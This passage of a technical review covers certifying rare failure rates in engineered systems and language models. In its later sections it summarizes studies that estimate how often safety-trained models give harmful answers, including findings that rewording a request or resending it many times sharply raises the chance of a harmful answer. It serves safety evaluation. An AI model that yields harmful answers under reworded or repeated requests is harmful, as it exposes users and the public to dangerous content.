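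If a supplier can rule out any capacity that demand exceeds with probability above 10ε, then M is 10. At β = 0.05, the supplier needs 29 scenarios from the most extreme cases of demand, whether the target ε is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. To draw them, the supplier must know how demand is distributed at those extremes.

Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart show how to construct C for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, and prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the optimum with high probability. One application is a rescue fund for a network of insurers that owe each other money. In an example with 15 parameters, ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻⁵, their method uses about 2,000 scenarios, compared with more than 200,000 under the 2006 rule. Campi and Garatti's exact condition would lower the 2006 figure to about 38,000, so much of the reduction comes from replacing a loose formula.

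Nemirovski and Shapiro proposed an earlier version for light tails in 2006. They drew scenarios from a more spread-out distribution, called a *majorizing* distribution, which makes violations more common. According to Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart, this reduces the number of scenarios to the order of ln(1/ε) but does not guarantee how close the design comes to the optimum.

For a supplier with Gaussian demand, the method can require more capacity than necessary. Multiplying every simulated demand by 3.7 raises the probability of a shortage from one in a million to one in ten, so 29 scenarios are enough at β = 0.05. The typical resulting capacity is 7.4 standard deviations above average demand, compared with 5.0 for an ordinary scenario design with three million samples. The smallest capacity that meets the one-in-a-million target is 4.75 standard deviations above average.

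*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the calibration cases come from a different distribution than the new ones. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its importance weight. The new case's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and includes it with that case's weight. The prediction set is finite only if that weight is at most a fraction ε of the total.

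Weighting corrects for the change in distribution, but it still needs a large calibration set. The weights of n calibration cases add up to n on average. With 3,000 cases and ε = 10⁻⁶, a new case gets a finite prediction set only if its weight is below about 0.003, and at most 0.3% of real cases can have a weight that low. The method assumes nothing about where large errors occur, so it can't use the knowledge that calm landings are safe.

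### When the simulator is wrong

Guarantees from simulated cases apply to the simulator, which may differ from the real system. *Memphis* (2026) builds a simulated task for an AI agent from a model's real-world attempt, and bounds how far simulator errors can move the agent's average score. The bound weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. For example, if a landing simulator is wrong only in gusts that affect one landing in 10,000, its errors change the average success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But that is 100 times a target failure rate of 10⁻⁶, and most failures may occur in those gusts.

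Several recent methods use real trials to account for simulator error. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) repeat each real trial in a matching simulation. They add the average difference between the real and simulated results to the average from a much larger set of simulations. The resulting confidence interval is valid for a finite sample, even if the simulator is biased.

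In a test of a robot arm with 60 real trials and 700 additional simulations, the interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Where simulation was informative, the method needed 20–25% fewer real trials. In another test, real and simulated results were almost uncorrelated, and simulation didn't help. More simulations can't make the interval much narrower than the uncertainty about the average difference between simulated and real results, which depends on the real trials. Even if all 60 pairs agreed, simulation and reality could still disagree in up to 4.9% of cases at β = 0.05.

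The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) doesn't need matched trials. For each possible failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before every real trial. If μ is correct, the bets are fair, so the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The tester rules out μ if the wealth reaches 1/β.

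A collection of simulators determines the size of the bets, and the simulators that predict the real results well gain influence. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the guarantee remains valid. The tester can also stop at any time without losing the guarantee, unlike with an ordinary holdout bound. In tests on synthetic data and three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from other valid methods.

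For rare failures, however, even perfect simulators can't reduce the number of real trials below the sample-size floor. A real trial without a failure can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1/(1−μ), because a larger bet could leave the gambler in debt after a failure. After n such trials, the wealth is at most 1/(1−μ)ⁿ, so it can reach 1/β only if (1−μ)ⁿ ≤ β, which is also the condition for the holdout bound.

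The same limit applies to any method that remains valid no matter how wrong the simulator is. Simulations can't help distinguish a system with a hidden fault from a perfect one if the simulator doesn't reproduce the fault.

Other methods make stronger assumptions. As Chen and Weng explain, Vincent and colleagues (2024) assume a limit on the gap between simulation and reality, and their certificate is valid only if that limit is correct. A later method, X4Val, replaces the matching simulations with a learned prediction for each real trial, but its guarantee holds only as the sample becomes very large.

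A tester could try to measure the gap between simulated and real results instead of assuming its size. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) does this across many scenarios and gives a finite-sample bound on how large the gap usually is. Its proof relies on an inequality whose error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenarios. Reducing that error to 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.05 would take more than 100 million scenarios.

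Staged trials with the real drone avoid the need for a simulator. If engineers can produce strong gusts at a test site with the right mix of speeds and directions, the weight bound applies directly to the real drone. With W = 10⁻³, 3,000 staged landings without a miss would certify a miss rate of 10⁻⁶. The engineers would still have to show that strong wind affects no more than one landing in 1,000, but weather records are much easier to collect than landings. They would also need a reason to believe that the drone never misses in calm weather.

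## Estimating rare outputs of language models

Unlike a drone, a language model lets the tester calculate the exact probability of each answer to a given request. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A tester who samples from an altered copy of the model can therefore calculate every importance weight exactly. The tester can also run the real model, so no simulator is needed. But nobody knows the distribution of requests that users will send. It changes over time, and some users choose their requests to make the model fail.

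*Output risk* is the probability Q(c) that the model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request c, and *request risk* is the chance that users send requests for which Q(c) is high. The violation probability V, which is the average of Q(c) over all requests, reflects both. V is 10⁻⁶ if every request has a Q of 10⁻⁶, but also if one request in a million always draws a harmful answer and the rest never do. Sending the same request many times can reveal the first problem, but finding the second requires new requests.

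### Random requests to a deterministic model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed output risk by always taking the model's most probable next token. They built requests by drawing tokens independently from eight known distributions, such as Python code or Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token would be the most probable. They ran small transformers with one, two or four layers on 4.3 billion random requests each to get reference probabilities, and tested the estimation methods on target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

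Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for requests that made the target token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations. The better of these split the final activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 runs into 4.3 billion synthetic cases.

On the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 5 for the best importance sampler and 9 for the splitting-and-recombining method. Always guessing the same well-chosen number would have given a typical error of a factor of about 14. These results overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester wouldn't have.

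Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find a request that causes the failure. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but we could easily estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. The recombining method's weakness is its independence assumption. Given many more runs, it stopped improving while still less accurate than importance sampling.

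Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same models and target tokens. Their method changes the activations instead of the text, and samples them from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations from ordinary requests. Its levels measure how far the target token's score falls below the highest score.

The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombining method tended to give estimates that were too high. Splitting was closer to the true probabilities on average, although its errors varied more from token to token. It scored better than the recombining method at all three model sizes when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombining method scored better because it usually overestimated.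 The comparison is rough for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Neither paper gives an upper confidence limit, and Parulekar and Liu describe their method as risk estimation, not certification. If an unusual phrase puts the model into a state to which the fitted distribution assigns far too little probability, splitting will underestimate the risk or miss it. A poor fit in the tails caused some severe underestimates in the experiments. The method can also count activations that no real text would produce.

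### Forecasting the worst request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of requests to predict the highest Q in a much larger set, where Q is the probability that a request produces a given dangerous output. They assumed that −ln Q for the most dangerous of n requests shrinks as a power of n. This assumption applies the light-tailed case of extreme value theory to a transformed version of Q. They fitted the relationship to the ten highest values in the small set.

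Suppose the worst request in 100 has a Q of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a Q of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests cuts −ln Q by a third. If every further tenfold increase does the same, the worst request in 10,000 will have a Q of 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 1.7% and the worst in a million 6.5%. A developer could predict this without having observed a harmful answer, provided they can measure values of Q as small as 10⁻⁶.

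Jones and colleagues avoided that difficulty in most of their tests by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. They generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low.

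A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. It covered only 10,000 requests, but the average error was just 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts have no confidence limits, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work. They also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the small set. Like any forecast from a fitted tail, they can miss a cause of failure that is absent from the sample, such as a rare new style of attack.

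### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured output risk directly by sending 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models with safety training. The table compares one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

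| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and with this many answers even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but two such errors per 100,000 answers would be enough to explain the whole 17.9%.

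To estimate Q(c) with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered copy of each model that was more willing to give harmful answers, then reweighted the results to correct for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for estimating how often models flatter users or make up facts in response to harmless but leading questions. For these behaviours, it helped most when they were rare.

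The evidence is weaker at the lowest rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, a plain sample of 10,000 contains one harmful answer on average, and finding one is consistent with any rate from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. The main comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Some estimates are far lower still, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. That could be the true rate, or the altered model may have missed the more likely kinds of harmful answer.

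In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested their estimates for rarer events against independently estimated probabilities. Their method trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, and limits how far it departs from the original so that the importance weights stay stable. Training needs a signal that points towards the event, but no examples of it. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters.

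For the simplest events, which depend on whether certain tokens appear, the method used over 800 times less computation on average than plain sampling at probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, including the computation for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to tell a rate of 10⁻⁸ from one of 10⁻⁵. But for a real harmful behaviour, a tester would have no reference probability to check the estimate against.

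### How much the wording matters

An accurate estimate for one request may be a poor predictor for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated Q by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's rate rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 with the most dangerous wording, a roughly 200,000-fold increase. If users were equally likely to use the original or any of its 25 rewordings, that wording alone would bring the average rate to 0.7%.

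Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but plain sampling confirmed that the effect was real. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully at least once in 100 tries for 11% of the originals and 61% of the most dangerous rewordings.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict risk on unseen requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a Q of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher Q is

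1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They present this as an application of extreme value theory, but take F directly from the observed estimates and don't fit a tail. The formula therefore predicts zero risk of any Q above the highest observed. Using 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, they closely predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This was an easy test because a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, and holding out whole subjects would be harder.

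### Sampling only from the original model

An altered model is useful for estimating rare failures only if it is prone to those same failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with a form of splitting that draws every token from the original model.

The method keeps a fixed number of partly written answers, all with equal weight at first. At regular checkpoints it groups them by how likely they seem to turn harmful, then evens out the group sizes. It copies answers in small groups that seem likely to turn harmful, dividing the weight among the copies, and drops answers from crowded groups that seem harmless, passing their weight to the rest of the group. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final weighted share of harmful answers is an unbiased estimate of their probability. The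 best versions group answers by the model's internal activations at early checkpoints and by the harmfulness score itself at later ones.

The first test estimated how often a model with 33 million weights would turn the opening of a children's story into something toxic. Every method used 14,336 samples per run. The table gives the average and standard deviation over 40 runs for one opening. The row for plain sampling is calculated from the reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

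| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, harmfulness score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, an earlier method that learns which partial answers to favour, was noisier here than plain sampling, as was the method of Angell and colleagues. The best weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but a single run was still typically wrong by more than the probability being estimated. Liu and colleagues report relative errors as low as 1%, but these are for the average of all 40 runs. The reference rate is also uncertain by about 28% because it is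 based on only 13 toxic stories.

The experiments also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. On Llama, the weighted ensemble's average estimate was closer to the reference than the other two methods' averages in all three categories that the main results cover.

| Category | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
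|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 0 |

At a rate of 2.6%, the tester doesn't need any of these methods. Plain sampling with 1,024 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, the same as the weighted ensemble's, and about 3,800 answers would reduce the relative error to 10%. At a rate of 0.25%, the weighted ensemble was more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points compared with 0.16 for plain sampling.

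Liu and colleagues also measured the error that results when a method targets too narrow a range of harmful outputs. They used each method to find extremely toxic stories, then widened the definition of "toxic" and reused the same samples. The true rate under the widest definition was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The two methods that favour particular outputs gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original kind of story. The best weighted ensembles gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

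The weighted ensemble makes no extra copies of openings that look harmless and may drop them to make room for others. Most runs would therefore still miss a rare harmful answer that begins this way, even though the estimate is unbiased.

### Lower limits and upper limits

None of these six papers gives an upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers, but the unbiased methods do give a lower limit. An estimate that is never negative and right on average has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true rate. A single estimate of 10⁻⁵ therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, as long as the judge identifies harmful answers correctly. A developer can use such a result to show that a model is too dangerous to release, but a low estimate doesn't show that it is safe.

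An upper limit would require a bound on the importance weights. Angell and colleagues can keep the weights finite by blending the original model into the altered one at every token, but the weights can still be very large because they multiply from token to token. For a single request, plain sampling is the simplest way to get a guarantee. If none of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the upper limit on Q(c) is 3 × 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.05.

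Even if a tester knew the exact output risk of every sampled request, they would still need a minimum number of requests. Suppose they could prove that Q is zero for 313 requests drawn at random from real traffic. Nearly 1% of other requests might still draw a harmful answer every time, so the limit on V would be 0.95% at β = 0.05. Meeting a stricter target would take as many requests as if the tester had sampled only one answer to each.

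Real traffic also poorly represents a determined attacker, who can reword a request or send it again. If a request has a Q of 10⁻⁴, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.
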